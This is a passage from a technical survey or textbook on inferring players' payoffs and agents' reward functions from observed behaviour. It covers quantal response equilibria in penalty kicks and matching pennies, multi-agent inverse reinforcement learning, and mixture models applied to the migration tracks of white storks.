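Let p be the probability that Lena shoots left and q the probability that Marco dives left. Shooting left earns her x(1 − q) on average, and shooting right earns her 2q. Diving left costs Marco 2(1 − p) on average, and diving right costs him xp. If they play a quantal response equilibrium (QRE) at temperature 1, the logarithm of each player's odds equals the advantage of going left:

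log(p / (1 − p)) = x(1 − q) − 2q

log(q / (1 − q)) = xp − 2(1 − p)

Over a long series, Lena shoots left 46.6% of the time and Marco dives left 68.9% of the time. Substituting these frequencies into either player's equation gives x = 4, so a goal on the left is worth twice as much to Lena as one on the right. She still shoots left slightly less than half the time because Marco guards that side, which makes it less attractive. An analyst who ignored Marco would conclude that she mildly prefers the right.

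Since there are two equations and one unknown, the analyst can also check the model. If the two values of x differ by more than chance could explain, either the players are not in a QRE at temperature 1 or the game is not zero-sum. After 100 penalties, the standard error of x is about 1.1 from Lena's equation and 0.8 from Marco's, so in this game the goalkeeper's dives give the better estimate of what the striker wants.

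### Too few equations

The same steps work for larger games. Let A(i, j) be the first player's payoff when that player takes action i and the opponent takes action j, and let p(i) and q(j) be the probabilities of those actions. Dividing each softmax probability by the probability of the same player's action 1 removes the normalising sum, and taking logarithms removes the exponential:

T × log(p(i) / p(1)) = [the sum over j of (A(i, j) − A(1, j)) × q(j)]

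T × log(q(j) / q(1)) = −[the sum over i of (A(i, j) − A(i, 1)) × p(i)]

The analyst can count how often each player takes each action. If the temperature T is also known, the payoffs are the only unknowns, and the equations are linear in them. If the players have m and n actions, there are (m − 1) + (n − 1) equations for mn payoffs. A game with two actions each has two equations for four payoffs, and a game with ten actions each has 18 equations for 100 payoffs. Observing more play makes the frequencies more accurate but adds no equations.

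The analyst therefore has to assume some structure. Liao and colleagues assume that each payoff is a weighted sum of d known features, much as the reward for a route in inverse reward design was a weighted sum of terrain counts. If Lena could aim at ten points and Marco could dive towards ten, the analyst would have 100 payoffs to find. But the payoffs might depend on only two features, the distance between the two points and the height of Lena's shot, and then the analyst would need to find only two weights.

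*What game are we playing?* (2018) trains a model to predict the payoff matrix of a zero-sum game from the circumstances in which people play it. It adjusts the model until the quantal response equilibrium (QRE) of the predicted game matches the observed actions. Because the model uses the same parameters throughout, observing play under different circumstances provides more equations for estimating them.

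With d features, the equations form a table of coefficients with one row per equation and one column per weight. Liao and colleagues proved that play determines the weights uniquely if and only if this table has rank d, meaning that no column is a combination of the others. This requires d to be at most m + n − 2, but that is not sufficient, because some equations may be redundant.

The estimator counts how often each player takes each action, puts the frequencies into the equations and finds the best-fitting weights by least squares. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of rounds. Rare actions make the estimates less reliable because the equations use logarithms of frequencies. If a player has taken an action only ten times, the logarithm of its frequency has a standard error of about 0.3, and it is undefined if the player has never taken the action.

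Liao and colleagues tested the method on simulated games with between 1,000 and a million rounds, repeating each test 100 times. In one game, which had two unknown weights, one player had four actions and the other had six. The errors in the weights and payoffs shrank at close to the predicted rate. In the other game, both players had six actions and there were six weights. The ten available equations had too low a rank to determine the weights, and the estimated payoffs did not converge on the true ones. However, the play predicted from those estimates did converge on the true play. Predicting accurately how opponents will play the same game is therefore weak evidence that the analyst has found their payoffs.

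When the rank is too low, the method can return a set of weight vectors instead of a single estimate. The set contains every vector that nearly satisfies the equations and isn't too large. Liao and colleagues proved that this set shrinks to the feasible set as the data grow.

### Matching pennies

Matching pennies is an extreme case. Rosa and Ben each show heads or tails. Rosa wins a stake s from Ben if the coins match, and he wins s from her if they differ. In the QRE, both show heads half the time, whatever the stake and the temperature. Heads and tails then each win half the time for both players, so the terms in s cancel and both players' equations become 0 = 0.

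Stakes of one penny and a thousand pounds therefore produce the same play, as does a stake of −s, where Ben wins when the coins match. An observer could not learn from even a million rounds how much the players care or which of them wants a match. With a single agent, the sign of the reward was ambiguous only if the agent might be acting against its own goals, but here it is impossible to determine even though Rosa and Ben both play sensibly.

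Play outside equilibrium would be more informative. Suppose Ben habitually shows heads 75% of the time and Rosa has noticed. If she wants a match, showing heads earns her s more on average than showing tails, where s is the stake. With a stake of 1 and a temperature of 1, she would show heads 73% of the time if she wanted a match and 27% if she wanted the coins to differ. With a stake of 2, she would show heads 88% of the time if she wanted a match. The analyst could therefore infer both the size and the sign of Rosa's payoff from her play, but would have to know that Rosa is responding to a habit and that Ben is not responding to her.

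### Swapped labels

Suppose someone has swapped the names on the penalty records, so that Marco's dives are in Lena's file and her shots are in his. Swapping p and q in the general equations exchanges the rows and columns of the fitted payoff table and reverses every sign, which gives Marco's payoff table. The analyst would conclude that Lena wants to keep the ball out of the net. The wrong table fits the swapped records as well as the true table fits the correct ones, so more data would not expose the mistake.

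An analyst who knows the rules can detect the swap. If the analyst knows that Lena is the striker and what the other three payoffs are, the swapped frequencies give x = 3.2 in Lena's equation and x = 0.7 in Marco's. Such a large disagreement over a long series shows that something is wrong.

The rules can even identify which player made which choice when the records don't. Suppose the records show only the two choices made at each penalty. Both players choose left at 32.1% of penalties and both choose right at 16.6%. Since they choose independently, one player must go left 46.6% of the time and the other 68.9%. The analyst can then try both assignments, and only the correct one gives the same x from both players' frequencies. This would fail in matching pennies, where both players have the same frequencies and either assignment fits.

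### Payoffs and temperature together

So far the analyst has known the temperature. If it is unknown, the analyst can't determine the size of the payoffs from play alone, because doubling both the payoffs and the temperature leaves play unchanged, as it did for a single driver. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, extended an earlier version of Liao and colleagues' method to estimate both the payoffs and the temperature. They assume that the analyst knows the length of the vector of feature weights, which measures the overall size of the payoffs, and they usually set it to 1. Least squares gives the weights divided by the temperature T. When the weight vector has length 1, this result has length 1/T, so the analyst can calculate T and then multiply the result by T to get the weights.

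Virk and colleagues proved that this determines both quantities if and only if the rank condition holds and the players do not choose evenly among all their actions. Matching pennies meets neither requirement.

They tested the method on simulated games with ten actions per player, five weights, a true temperature of 2 and 10,000 rounds. The average error in the weights was 0.12. Liao and colleagues' method had an error of 0.14 when given the correct temperature, 0.50 when given a temperature of 1, and 1.04 when given a temperature of 4. The last two errors are almost entirely errors of scale. The estimated weights scale with the assumed temperature, so for a true weight vector of length 1, halving the temperature produces an error of 0.5 and doubling it produces an error of 1.

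The new method avoids these errors because it is given the correct scale in another form. If the assumed length is wrong, the estimated payoffs and temperature are wrong by the same factor, but the relative sizes of the weights are still right. These show what matters most to a player, but not how much the player cares about the game as a whole.

One known payoff can also fix the scale. In the penalty game, the analyst knows that a goal on the right is worth 2. With x and T both unknown, the two equations have a single solution, x = 4 and T = 1. But the analyst needs both equations to find x and T, so neither is left to check the model.

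Both methods also assume that the two players have the same temperature. If Marco's differed from Lena's, the penalty game would have three unknowns and only two equations.

### Collecting every payoff that fits

Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, assume only that the players are in or close to a Nash equilibrium, without assuming softmax choice or any structure in the payoffs. They ask how many rounds an analyst needs to watch to estimate the whole feasible set. As with a single agent, this set always includes a reward of zero everywhere.

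The task can be impossible if the players are in an exact equilibrium. Suppose Marco always dives left. If Lena always shoots right, then shooting right must be at least as good for her as shooting left, and it could be far better. But if she shoots left even once in a million penalties, the two must be equally good, because in an exact equilibrium she would never choose the worse one. The two cases have very different feasible sets, yet in either case a sample of 1,000 penalties would almost certainly contain only shots to the right. Barbara and colleagues proved that no fixed number of rounds is enough to tell such cases apart.

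One solution is to assume that players take every action they use at all with at least some minimum probability. If that minimum is 1%, an analyst needs to watch about 300 rounds to have a 95% chance of seeing a given action of this kind at least once. After identifying which actions are in use, the analyst needs a further number of rounds proportional to

(n + log(1/δ)) / ε²

where n is the number of actions each player has, ε is the acceptable error in the payoffs and δ is the acceptable probability of a larger error. Halving the acceptable error requires four times as many rounds.

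The other solution is to allow each player to fall short of their best response by up to α, like the limits on imperfect demonstrators. A very rare shot to the left then hardly changes the feasible set. For small errors, the number of rounds needed is proportional to

(n + log(1/δ)) / (ε²α)

so reducing α from 0.1 to 0.01 requires ten times as much data. A strict assumption about the players' skill narrows the feasible set but makes it harder to estimate.

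A simple procedure achieves these rates. It counts how often the players take each action and keeps every payoff matrix for which those frequencies would be an equilibrium. If the players are only close to equilibrium, the frequencies need only be an equilibrium to within α. Barbara and colleagues proved that no other method can do much better in the worst case. The rates are the same for zero-sum games and for games in which the players' payoffs are unrelated, so knowing that the players are opponents rules out many payoffs but reduces the worst-case number of rounds by at most a constant factor.

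### From single rounds to football

Most contests last longer than one move, and an action can be valuable because of the states it leads to. The analyst must therefore separate the immediate reward from what the player expects to gain later. Liao and colleagues do this by working backwards from the end of the game. At the last step, no later rewards remain, so the payoffs they infer from play are the rewards. At each earlier step, they infer the total value of each pair of actions in the same way, estimate from the records which states tend to follow, and subtract the value of those states. The reward at a given step is unique only if the rank condition holds at that step and every later one.

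They tested this on a simulated game with four states, six steps and five actions per player. Increasing the data from 10,000 to 100,000 samples reduced the error in predicted play by a factor of 2.9, close to the 3.2 that a 1/√N rate implies. The error in the estimated rewards fell by a factor of only 1.7, from 2.46 to 1.44. Predictions also improved much more than rewards in the single-round game with six weights.

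*Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Zero-sum Games* (Lin, Beling and Cogill, 2014), the earliest work on this problem, uses a toy version of football with two players on a grid of four rows and five columns. Each player tries to carry the ball into one of two goal squares on the opponent's side, and if they collide, the ball may change hands. The analyst knows both players' complete policies and assumes they are a minimax pair, meaning that each player does as well as possible against the opponent's best reply.

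This assumption gives a list of linear inequalities that the rewards must satisfy. Many reward functions satisfy them, so the method picks the one with the highest prior probability. An agent that used the rewards learned from the weakest priors had no chance of winning the game, while the strongest priors led to rewards essentially as good as the true ones. Lin and colleagues found that specifying in the prior which rewards are related mattered more than starting with good guesses of their values. For example, the prior can specify that a shot's chance of success depends only on where the player stands.

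In *Comparison of Multi-agent and Single-agent Inverse Learning on a Simulated Soccer Example* (2014), Lin, Beling and Cogill treated player B as part of A's environment, which turns the problem into ordinary IRL for A. The rewards this method recovered were much further from the true ones than those from the two-player method, although both methods had B's full policy. The likely reason, they suggest, is that the one-player method doesn't use the fact that B is also playing well. In a zero-sum game, B prefers moves that hurt A, so B's choices are direct evidence about A's rewards.

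*Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Certain General-sum Stochastic Games* (2018) used a similar football game but assumed only that the players were foes, not that their rewards added up to zero. The players could then, for instance, disagree about how likely a shot was to succeed.

### Larger games with unknown rules

These methods need a list of all the states, and the football methods also need a model of how each move changes the game. *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and Ermon, 2019) introduced MA-AIRL, which instead needs only recordings of expert play and a simulator in which artificial players can practise. Later researchers often compare their own methods with MA-AIRL.

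For each agent, MA-AIRL trains two neural networks. The imitator chooses actions and is trained to play like the expert, while the discriminator is trained to distinguish the expert's actions from the imitator's. The discriminator contains an estimate of the agent's reward function, so improving the discriminator also improves the estimate. A separate term accounts for potential shaping, which would otherwise distort the estimated rewards without affecting play.

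MA-AIRL also uses a different kind of equilibrium from the QRE. It assumes that expert play looks like the long-run result of a process in which agents take turns choosing a softmax response to the actions that the others have just chosen. Their actions can be correlated under this process, whereas in a QRE agents respond to each other's probabilities and choose independently.

One of the games Yu and colleagues used to test MA-AIRL was keep-away. A runner tries to reach a particular landmark, while an adversary has to guess which one from the runner's movements and get in the way. MA-AIRL was given 200 expert games of 50 steps each but no information about whether the agents were partners or opponents. The table compares it with MA-GAIL, a method that imitates experts without trying to recover their rewards. When both players were experts, the runner scored −6.80.

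| Measure | MA-GAIL | MA-AIRL |
|---|---|---|
| Score of learned runner against expert adversary (higher is better) | −6.98 | −6.79 |
| Score of expert runner against learned adversary (lower means a better adversary) | −6.92 | −7.37 |
| Correlation of runner's inferred and true rewards | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Correlation of adversary's inferred and true rewards | 0.39 | 0.67 |

The scores varied by about 0.3 between training runs, so the difference between the two learned runners may be due to chance. The improvement in the inferred rewards is clearer. Even so, MA-AIRL matched the experts' scores with rewards that correlated at only about 0.7 with the true ones.

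In *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations*, Haynam, Khoja and colleagues (2025) replaced adversarial training between networks with a more direct calculation. Their method, MAMQL, learns the value of each agent's actions, averaged over what the other agents tend to do, and then looks for rewards that would produce those values. In three simulated environments, one of them purely cooperative, it often did two to five times better than earlier methods on measures including reward recovery.

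Haynam and colleagues keep each agent's label in the data so that the method learns each reward function from the right agent's point of view. They note that one could shuffle the labels if the agents had perfectly symmetric roles. Between opponents, shuffling would be safe only if the data described everything relative to the player, in terms such as "my goal" and "your goal". The data from the football game use fixed grid squares instead, so shuffling would mix A's reward function with its negative, and the two would tend to cancel out.

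### More than one equilibrium

A zero-sum game can have several Nash equilibria, but each player's expected payoff is the same in all of them, and a player can follow any of them without knowing which one the opponent has chosen. Other games don't guarantee this. When players make softmax choices, the equilibrium is called a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), and *Large Scale Learning of Agent Rationality in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2019) cites a proof that a zero-sum game has only one.

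In other games, different equilibria can give the players very different payoffs, so it is risky to train new agents on inferred rewards. In Freihaut and Ramponi's stag hunt, two hunters get 3 each if both hunt stag, 1 each if both hunt hare, and 0 each if they differ. One reward function that fits two hunters who always hunt stag gives them 2 each for doing so and −10 each if both hunt hare. If they differ, the hare hunter gets 2 and the stag hunter gets −1.

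Under these inferred rewards, one player hunting hare while the other hunts stag is also an equilibrium. The hare hunter would get 2 whichever it hunts, and the stag hunter would fall from −1 to −10 by switching. Two machines trained on the inferred rewards could settle into this pattern and catch nothing in the real game.

Freihaut and Ramponi therefore judge inferred rewards by the play they lead to. Their measure, the Nash imitation gap, is the most that any player could gain in the true game by changing only their own policy. For the two machines the gap is 3, because the one hunting hare could join the other and earn 3 instead of 0. The gap is zero for any equilibrium of the true game, so it doesn't penalise agents for reaching a different equilibrium from the recorded one, even if everybody does worse in it.

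They also considered a stricter definition of the feasible set, which would keep only reward functions that fit every equilibrium of the true game. This would exclude the reward function that misled the two machines, since it does not make hunting hare together an equilibrium. But the analyst normally sees only one equilibrium, and computing even one is impractical in large games that are not zero-sum. This is partly why they turned to softmax choice.

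In one case, softmax choices determine more than a player's reward averaged over the opponent's actions. If the game is zero-sum and each reward is the sum of a part that depends on one player's action and a part that depends on the other's, the analyst can recover the rewards up to a constant. In a game with a single round, the opponent's part adds the same amount to all of a player's options, so it drops out of the comparison. The equations for each player are then the same as for a single agent, and there are exactly as many equations as unknown differences in reward. But players in such a game don't need to guess what their opponent will do. The result doesn't cover penalties or matching pennies, because the value of going left or showing heads depends on the other player's action.

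## White storks: unlabelled trajectories with different goals

Biologists who track wild animals usually don't know what each animal is trying to do, whereas a football analyst knows which goal each player is attacking. A GPS tag on a white stork records which bird flew where in autumn, but not whether the bird was trying to reach Africa or stay in Europe. Each record is one agent's whole trajectory, with no label for its goal.

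An analyst can fit one reward function to all the tracks, or sort the tracks into groups and fit one to each group. A single reward function was useless for Ruth and Omar, who wanted opposite things, but it can work for agents who almost agree.

### Pooling teachers who almost agree

Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*, assume that every teacher has a noisy copy of one underlying reward function. Reward is again a weighted sum of features, and teacher i's weights are

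wᵢ = w* + ηᵢ

where w* is the common set of weights and ηᵢ is random noise, independent for each teacher. Each teacher acts perfectly by their own weights, and the analyst sees one trajectory from each.

The analyst pools the trajectories and applies an ordinary IRL method that matches their average feature counts, such as maximum entropy IRL. Two policies with the same feature counts have the same total reward under any weights, including the unknown w*. The learned policy therefore does about as well under w* as copying a randomly chosen teacher on each trip.

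The guarantee can require many teachers. With ten features between −1 and 1, a w* of length 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, total reward can reach about 32. Keeping the learned policy within 1 of the random teacher with 95% probability then requires about 266,000 teachers under the formula.

If the noise is small, a randomly chosen teacher does nearly as well as the best policy. The shortfall grows with the noise and, in the worst case, with the number of features. Adding teachers doesn't remove it, because some of the new ones will be wrong too. Noothigattu and colleagues also constructed a choice between three options, with two versions of w* that have different best options. Under both versions, each option is best for exactly a third of the teachers. No algorithm could tell the versions apart, even from an endless record of the teachers' choices, so none can be sure of beating a randomly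 chosen teacher.

The analyst can do better in easier cases, where each teacher makes a single choice and the noise is Gaussian with a known spread, by searching for the weights that predict the observed share of each option. Noothigattu and colleagues simulated 500 teachers choosing among a compromise that was good on two features and two rivals that each excelled on one. The compromise was best under w*, but at some settings it was the least popular option because the noise led most teachers to choose one of the rivals. Picking the most popular option failed at those settings, while the search still found the compromise unless almost no teachers had chosen it.

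All this relies on the common reward function being worth finding. Ruth's +2 and Omar's −2 also fit the formula if we treat them as large noise around a w* of zero. Every policy is optimal under a w* of zero, so a policy learned from their pooled trips would be optimal too, even though it would suit neither driver.

### What a second choice reveals

As the shared-car example showed, two choices on the same trip can reveal opposed tastes that the overall share hides. If half of all drivers have Ruth's taste and half have Omar's, drivers choose the coast road both times on (0.88² + 0.12²) / 2 = 39.5% of trips, compared with 25% if every choice were independent. The excess of 14.5 percentage points equals the variance across drivers in the probability of taking the coast road, which would be zero if all drivers were alike.

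Two choices per trip are not enough to determine what the groups are like. If 40% of drivers took the coast road 97% of the time and the other 60% took it 19% of the time, the overall share would still be 50%, and both choices would be the coast road in 39.5% of trips. A third choice distinguishes the two explanations, because all three choices would be the coast road in 34.3% of trips with Ruth's and Omar's groups and in 36.5% with the unequal groups.

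Even with three linked choices, the analyst cannot tell which group's reward function a self-driving car should adopt. The analyst could give the car the larger group's reward function or let each passenger choose, but neither rule follows from the trips. Anonymous market orders do not have even these links between choices.

### Sorting and fitting together

If the analyst knew which group each trajectory came from, fitting the reward functions would be ordinary IRL. If the analyst knew the reward functions, sorting the trajectories would be a simple use of Bayes' theorem. Expectation-maximisation (EM) alternates between the two tasks. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues first applied it to IRL in 2011, according to Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *LiMIIRL*, who set out the steps:

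1. Guess a reward function for each group and the share of trajectories that each group produced.
2. For each trajectory, multiply each group's share by the probability that the group's policy would produce the whole trajectory. Divide by the sum over all groups to get the probability that the trajectory belongs to each one.
3. Refit each group's reward function to all the trajectories, weighted by these probabilities. Set the group's share to its average probability.
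4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

In the driving example, the analyst might start by guessing that group A takes the coast road 60% of the time, group B takes it 40%, and the groups are equally large. A trip with two coast-road choices has a probability of 0.36 under A and 0.16 under B, so it has a 69% chance of belonging to A. A trip with one of each has a 50% chance, and a trip with two motorway choices has a 31% chance. When each trip is weighted by its chance of belonging to each group, the coast road accounts for 65% of A's choices and 35% of B's. Further rounds raise A's figure to 72%, 79%, 84%, 87% and finally 88%, which corresponds to the true reward difference of 2.

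The result depends on the starting guess. If A starts at 40% and B at 60%, the two groups swap names. If both start at 50%, every trip is equally likely to belong to either group, so the estimates never change. In larger problems, EM can also stop at a local optimum, where every small change makes the fit worse even though a much better solution exists.

Snoswell and colleagues measured this on a simulated grid where each agent preferred one of three terrains. They compared random starting guesses with a warm start, which clusters the trajectories by their feature counts and then fits a reward function to each cluster. They gave a third method the true groups. The table shows averages over 100 random maps, and lower is better in every column.

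| Method | Rounds of EM | Misfit to new trajectories | Sorting error | Reward error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | 17.2 | 20.1 | 0.13 | 6.8 |
| Warm start | 3.4 | 19.7 | 0.03 | 3.7 |
| True groups known | – | 19.7 | 0.04 | 3.7 |

With a good starting point, EM did almost as well without labels as with them, though the three kinds of agent were easy to tell apart. With random starting points, it fitted new trajectories almost as well, but its reward error was nearly twice as large. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that EM has found the real goals.

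Snoswell and colleagues also applied the method to taxi trips in Porto, on a network of 292,604 road segments. The warm start saved over two hours of computing but did not improve the fit, and the trips did not form clearly separate clusters. Between 85% and 90% of drivers seemed to prefer roads with higher speed limits, while the rest differed in the districts and types of road they favoured. These groupings can't be checked because the true groups are unknown. Some of the preferences may also be the passengers' rather than the drivers', since a passenger can ask for the cheapest or fastest route.

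### How many groups?

Analysts have to choose the number of groups before running EM. Adding a group almost always improves the fit, so they often use the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which adds a penalty for every extra parameter. They fit the model with one group, two groups and so on, and keep the version with the lowest BIC.

A Dirichlet process lets the number change during fitting instead. Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, combined it with neural networks that represent the reward functions. Their method revisits one trajectory at a time. Before considering the route, it assigns these probabilities:

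- existing group k: Mₖ / (M − 1 + α)
- a new group: α / (M − 1 + α)

Here M is the number of trajectories, Mₖ is how many of the others are in group k, and α is a constant that controls how readily new groups form. With ten trajectories and α = 1, if six of the other nine are in one group and three in another, the probabilities are 60% and 30% for those groups and 10% for a new one. The method multiplies each probability by the probability of the trajectory under that group's policy, draws a group at random in proportion to the results, deletes any empty groups and updates the reward functions.

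Bighashdel and colleagues ran tests in a simulated world with one to six true goals. Versions fixed at two or five groups did worse when the true number of goals was different, while the adaptive versions were less sensitive to that number. But the analyst still has to choose α. With three true goals, values between 0.5 and 1 worked best. Smaller values produced fewer groups and larger values produced more, and both increased the error.

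### The same goal at different temperatures

Two agents with the same goal can also leave different tracks because one is more erratic. Suppose the coast road has a reward 2 higher than the motorway for every driver, but careful drivers choose at temperature 1 and erratic drivers at temperature 4. The careful drivers take the coast road 88% of the time and the erratic ones 62%. An analyst who assumes a temperature of 1 for everyone will infer reward differences of 2 and 0.5, and report that the second group cares only a quarter as much about the coast.

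A third option helps to distinguish differences in temperature from differences in taste. Suppose a village road is worth 1 more than the motorway to everyone. At temperature 1, the log odds of choosing each road over the motorway are 2 for the coast road and 1 for the village road. At temperature 4, they are 0.5 and 0.25. Raising the temperature shrinks both by the same factor, so their ratio stays at 2. A driver with log odds of 0.5 for the coast road and 1 for the village road must have different tastes, because no change of temperature can reverse the order.

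Zhu, Fang and Zheng (2026), in *TRAIL-IRL*, built this distinction into a mixture model. It has K reward functions and H temperatures, and each trajectory has one of each throughout. Leaving out factors that are the same for every group, the probability of a trajectory is

the sum over all k and h of ω(k, h) × [the product of π(a | s; reward k, temperature h) over its steps]

where ω(k, h) is the share of trajectories with reward k and temperature h, and π is the policy that follows from that pair. The policy is that of maximum causal entropy IRL. Every reward function appears with the same set of temperatures, which keeps the model small. With five features, four reward functions and three temperatures, it has 30 free parameters. Twelve separate reward functions with one temperature would need 60.

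### When the hidden classes are identifiable

Zhu and colleagues proved that long enough trajectories determine K, H, the reward functions, the temperatures and all the shares, apart from the order of the labels. The theorem has several conditions:

- The analyst knows the features, the discount factor, the starting probabilities and how each action changes the state.
- An agent can eventually get from any state to any other.
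- The reward functions all differ, the temperatures all differ, and every combination of the two occurs.
- In each state, the rewards average zero over the actions, and each reward function as a whole has a size of 1.

The last condition is a convention rather than an assumption about animals. Requiring the reward to average to zero selects one reward function from each family whose members differ only by potential shaping. Fixing the reward's size removes the ambiguity between large rewards at a high temperature and small rewards at a low temperature.

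A stork therefore has a high temperature in the model whether it chooses erratically or cares little about everything. Either could also explain the behaviour of the second group of drivers above.

The proof first considers an endless trajectory, in which the frequency of each action in each state reveals the agent's policy. The policy then determines the scaled reward function and the temperature. For finite trajectories, a length of

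2 × K × H × (number of states) − 1

steps is always enough. With two groups and one state this gives three, the number of linked choices that separated the two explanations of the drivers' trips.

### What length and number each contribute

Zhu and colleagues tested the method on an 80-cell grid with two goals, in opposite corners, and two temperatures, 0.5 and 1.5. The trajectories came from four equally common classes. The table shows averages over 50 runs. Agreement with the true classes ranges from 0 for chance to 1 for a perfect match, and a reward error of 0 is perfect.

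| Steps per trajectory | Agreement, 50 trajectories | Agreement, 300 trajectories | Reward error, 50 trajectories | Reward error, 300 trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Adding more trajectories improved the reward functions but hardly helped to sort individual trajectories by goal, because each trajectory still contained only a few choices. Longer trajectories improved both. The theorem requires 639 steps here, but 100 steps gave good reward functions, so its condition is much stricter than necessary.

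The method did worse on harder cases. With four temperatures instead of two, agreement at 1,000 steps fell to 0.46, although the reward functions were still accurate. With three goals and 300 trajectories, the average reward error rose from 0.07 at 100 steps to 0.18 at 2,000. The error varied widely between runs, probably because some stopped at local optima.

Zhu and colleagues then fitted four reward functions and a single temperature to the data that had two goals and two temperatures. Agreement at 1,000 steps dropped from 0.97 to 0.50, and the reward error rose from 0.02 to 0.71. Sorting the trajectories perfectly by goal and ignoring temperature would give an agreement of exactly 0.50. Two of the four reward functions must therefore have accounted for almost all the trajectories, while the other two resembled neither real goal. An analyst who treated all four as real would report two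 preferences that no agent had. This error would be hard to detect from predictions, because the score per action on new trajectories was only about 0.1% worse.

The spare reward functions were useless partly because every reward function had to have a size of 1. Without that rule, four reward functions at one temperature, in two pairs that differed only in size, could reproduce the data exactly. The analyst would then mistake erratic agents for half-hearted ones, as in the driving example. BIC offers some protection, since it selected the correct numbers of goals and temperatures in 90% to 100% of runs when the candidates included several temperatures. Even among models with one temperature, it favoured the true number of goals.

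### Four goals for 79 storks

The stork data came from a long-running tracking study in south-west Germany. Zhu and colleagues used one position per day, close to noon, from August to October in the years 2013 to 2023. This gave 140 autumn tracks from 79 birds and 10,343 daily steps. The researchers divided the migration corridor into 7,893 squares, each 20 km wide. A bird could stay in its square or move in one of eight directions, and the reward depended on its expected location the next day and on whether it stayed put.

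The model with the best BIC had four reward functions and three temperatures, at 0.54, 0.80 and 1.05. The table assigns each track to its most probable combination. The mean ages weight every track by its probability of belonging to the class, and a bird's first autumn counts as age zero.

| Pattern that the reward function favours | Tracks | Mean age in years | Tracks at low, medium and high temperature |
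|---|---|---|---|
| Flying south-west with few stops | 23 | 0.17 | 17, 4, 2 |
| Flying south-west with more stops | 45 | 0.96 | 0, 5, 40 |
| Staying in the north | 66 | 2.40 | 7, 44, 15 |
| Flying far south through the Sahara | 6 | 1.02 | 0, 0, 6 |

The evidence for several temperatures is much stronger than for exactly four goals. The best model with one temperature scored 179 points worse on BIC, while three goals with three temperatures scored only 1.75 points worse. But the extra temperatures might also reflect factors the model leaves out, such as the weather.

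The data fall well short of the theorem's conditions. With 7,893 squares and 12 combinations, the formula gives a minimum of 189,431 steps per track, or more than 2,000 autumns of daily positions. The average track has 74. The theorem also requires every combination to occur, but three of the 12 have practically no birds. The groups may still be right. In a simulation with one empty combination, the method estimated that combination's share at 0.2% and recovered the rest well. But because the tracks are so short, the patterns of whole groups are more trustworthy than the classification of any single bird.

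Zhu and colleagues did not use age in the fitting, so a correlation between age and group membership is evidence that the groups did not come from noise alone. Each extra year of age was associated with a fall of 5.5 percentage points in the probability that a bird belonged to the direct south-west group, and a rise of 10.8 points for the northern group.

It is less clear whether the groups differ in their goals. Zhu and colleagues cite evidence that adult storks outcompete young ones at landfill sites and eat nearly four times as much in the best feeding areas. An old bird that stays in the north and a young one that leaves could both want food, but only the old bird could get it near home. The model has no feature for food, so it can only represent a difference in access to food as a difference in preference for places.

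Birds with higher temperatures also tended to be further ahead of others with the same goal on the same day. Going from the lowest temperature to the highest corresponded to a rise of about a quarter of the ranking. Zhu and colleagues connect this with earlier research in which the leading storks of a flock circled irregularly in search of rising air and the followers copied them, but noon positions in 20 km squares are too coarse to show how a bird circles. A simpler possible explanation is that eight of the nine actions are moves, so a more random bird stays put less often and may therefore get further ahead. The model also treats every track as independent, although storks that fly together influence each other, as the leading and following mice did.

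### Goals that change on the way

All these mixtures assume that an agent keeps one goal for the whole trajectory. A stork that flies south and settles there fits this assumption, because one reward function can give a higher reward to a particular region. A stork that waits in the north for a month and then leaves is harder to fit. The model includes the bird's position but not the date, so it can only explain the departure as chance.

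Suppose a driver takes the coast road at five junctions, gets a phone call about an early meeting, and then takes the motorway at the next five. Ruth's and Omar's policies each give this trip a probability of about 1 in 78,000, so EM would split it evenly between their groups. A driver with no preference would make the same trip with a probability of about 1 in 1,000. An analyst who lets the number of groups grow might therefore add a group of indifferent drivers, although this driver had a clear preference at every junction.

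A model with switching goals avoids this mistake. If a driver starts with either goal and has a 10% chance of changing it between junctions, a trip with a single switch halfway through has a probability of about 0.6%, six times the figure for an indifferent driver. The model needs the order of the choices as well as the links between them, since the same ten choices in alternation would be much less probable. Michini and How's 2012 method sorts individual observations instead of whole trajectories, so one demonstration can serve several subgoals.

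### Private goals and shared constraints

Agents with different goals may still face the same obstacles. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, infer both from unlabelled trajectories. In their example, one agent likes to walk on grass and another on rocks, and neither can enter water. Each has its own reward function Rₖ, but both have the same set C of forbidden states. A trajectory that avoids C has the probability

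exp(total reward under Rₖ) ÷ [the sum of the same exponential over every trajectory that avoids C]

and any trajectory that enters C has a probability of zero.

The method, MOCI, adds a step to EM. After updating the groups and their reward functions, it calculates, for each state that no agent visited, how much forbidding that state would raise the data's probability. Forbidding an unvisited state removes only trajectories that no agent took from the sum that normalizes the probability, so the data's probability cannot fall. The increase is large when the state lies on a route that the agents should have found attractive. MOCI repeatedly forbids the state with the largest increase until that increase drops below a threshold.

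The difference in goals makes obstacles easier to infer here. If only the grass-lover had avoided a rocky tile, its dislike of rock would explain the detour. When agents with opposite tastes both avoid a tile that would have been a good shortcut for each of them, an obstacle is the more likely reason.

Shah and colleagues used ten trajectories from each agent. On a grid of 25 cells, the average squared error in the inferred constraints was 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two earlier methods that assume all agents have the same goal. Most of this improvement does not seem to come from separating the agents. When Shah and colleagues ran MOCI with a single group over 50 sets of trajectories, the error was 0.027, compared with 0.023 for two groups. Pooling the agents hardly affected the estimate of where neither could go, although it would have made any estimate of their individual goals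 unreliable.

MOCI also marked some ordinary tiles as forbidden because no agent happened to visit them. Raising the threshold reduces these errors but can make MOCI miss real obstacles. More varied goals would also help, since a third agent with a reason to cross one of those tiles would show that it was open.

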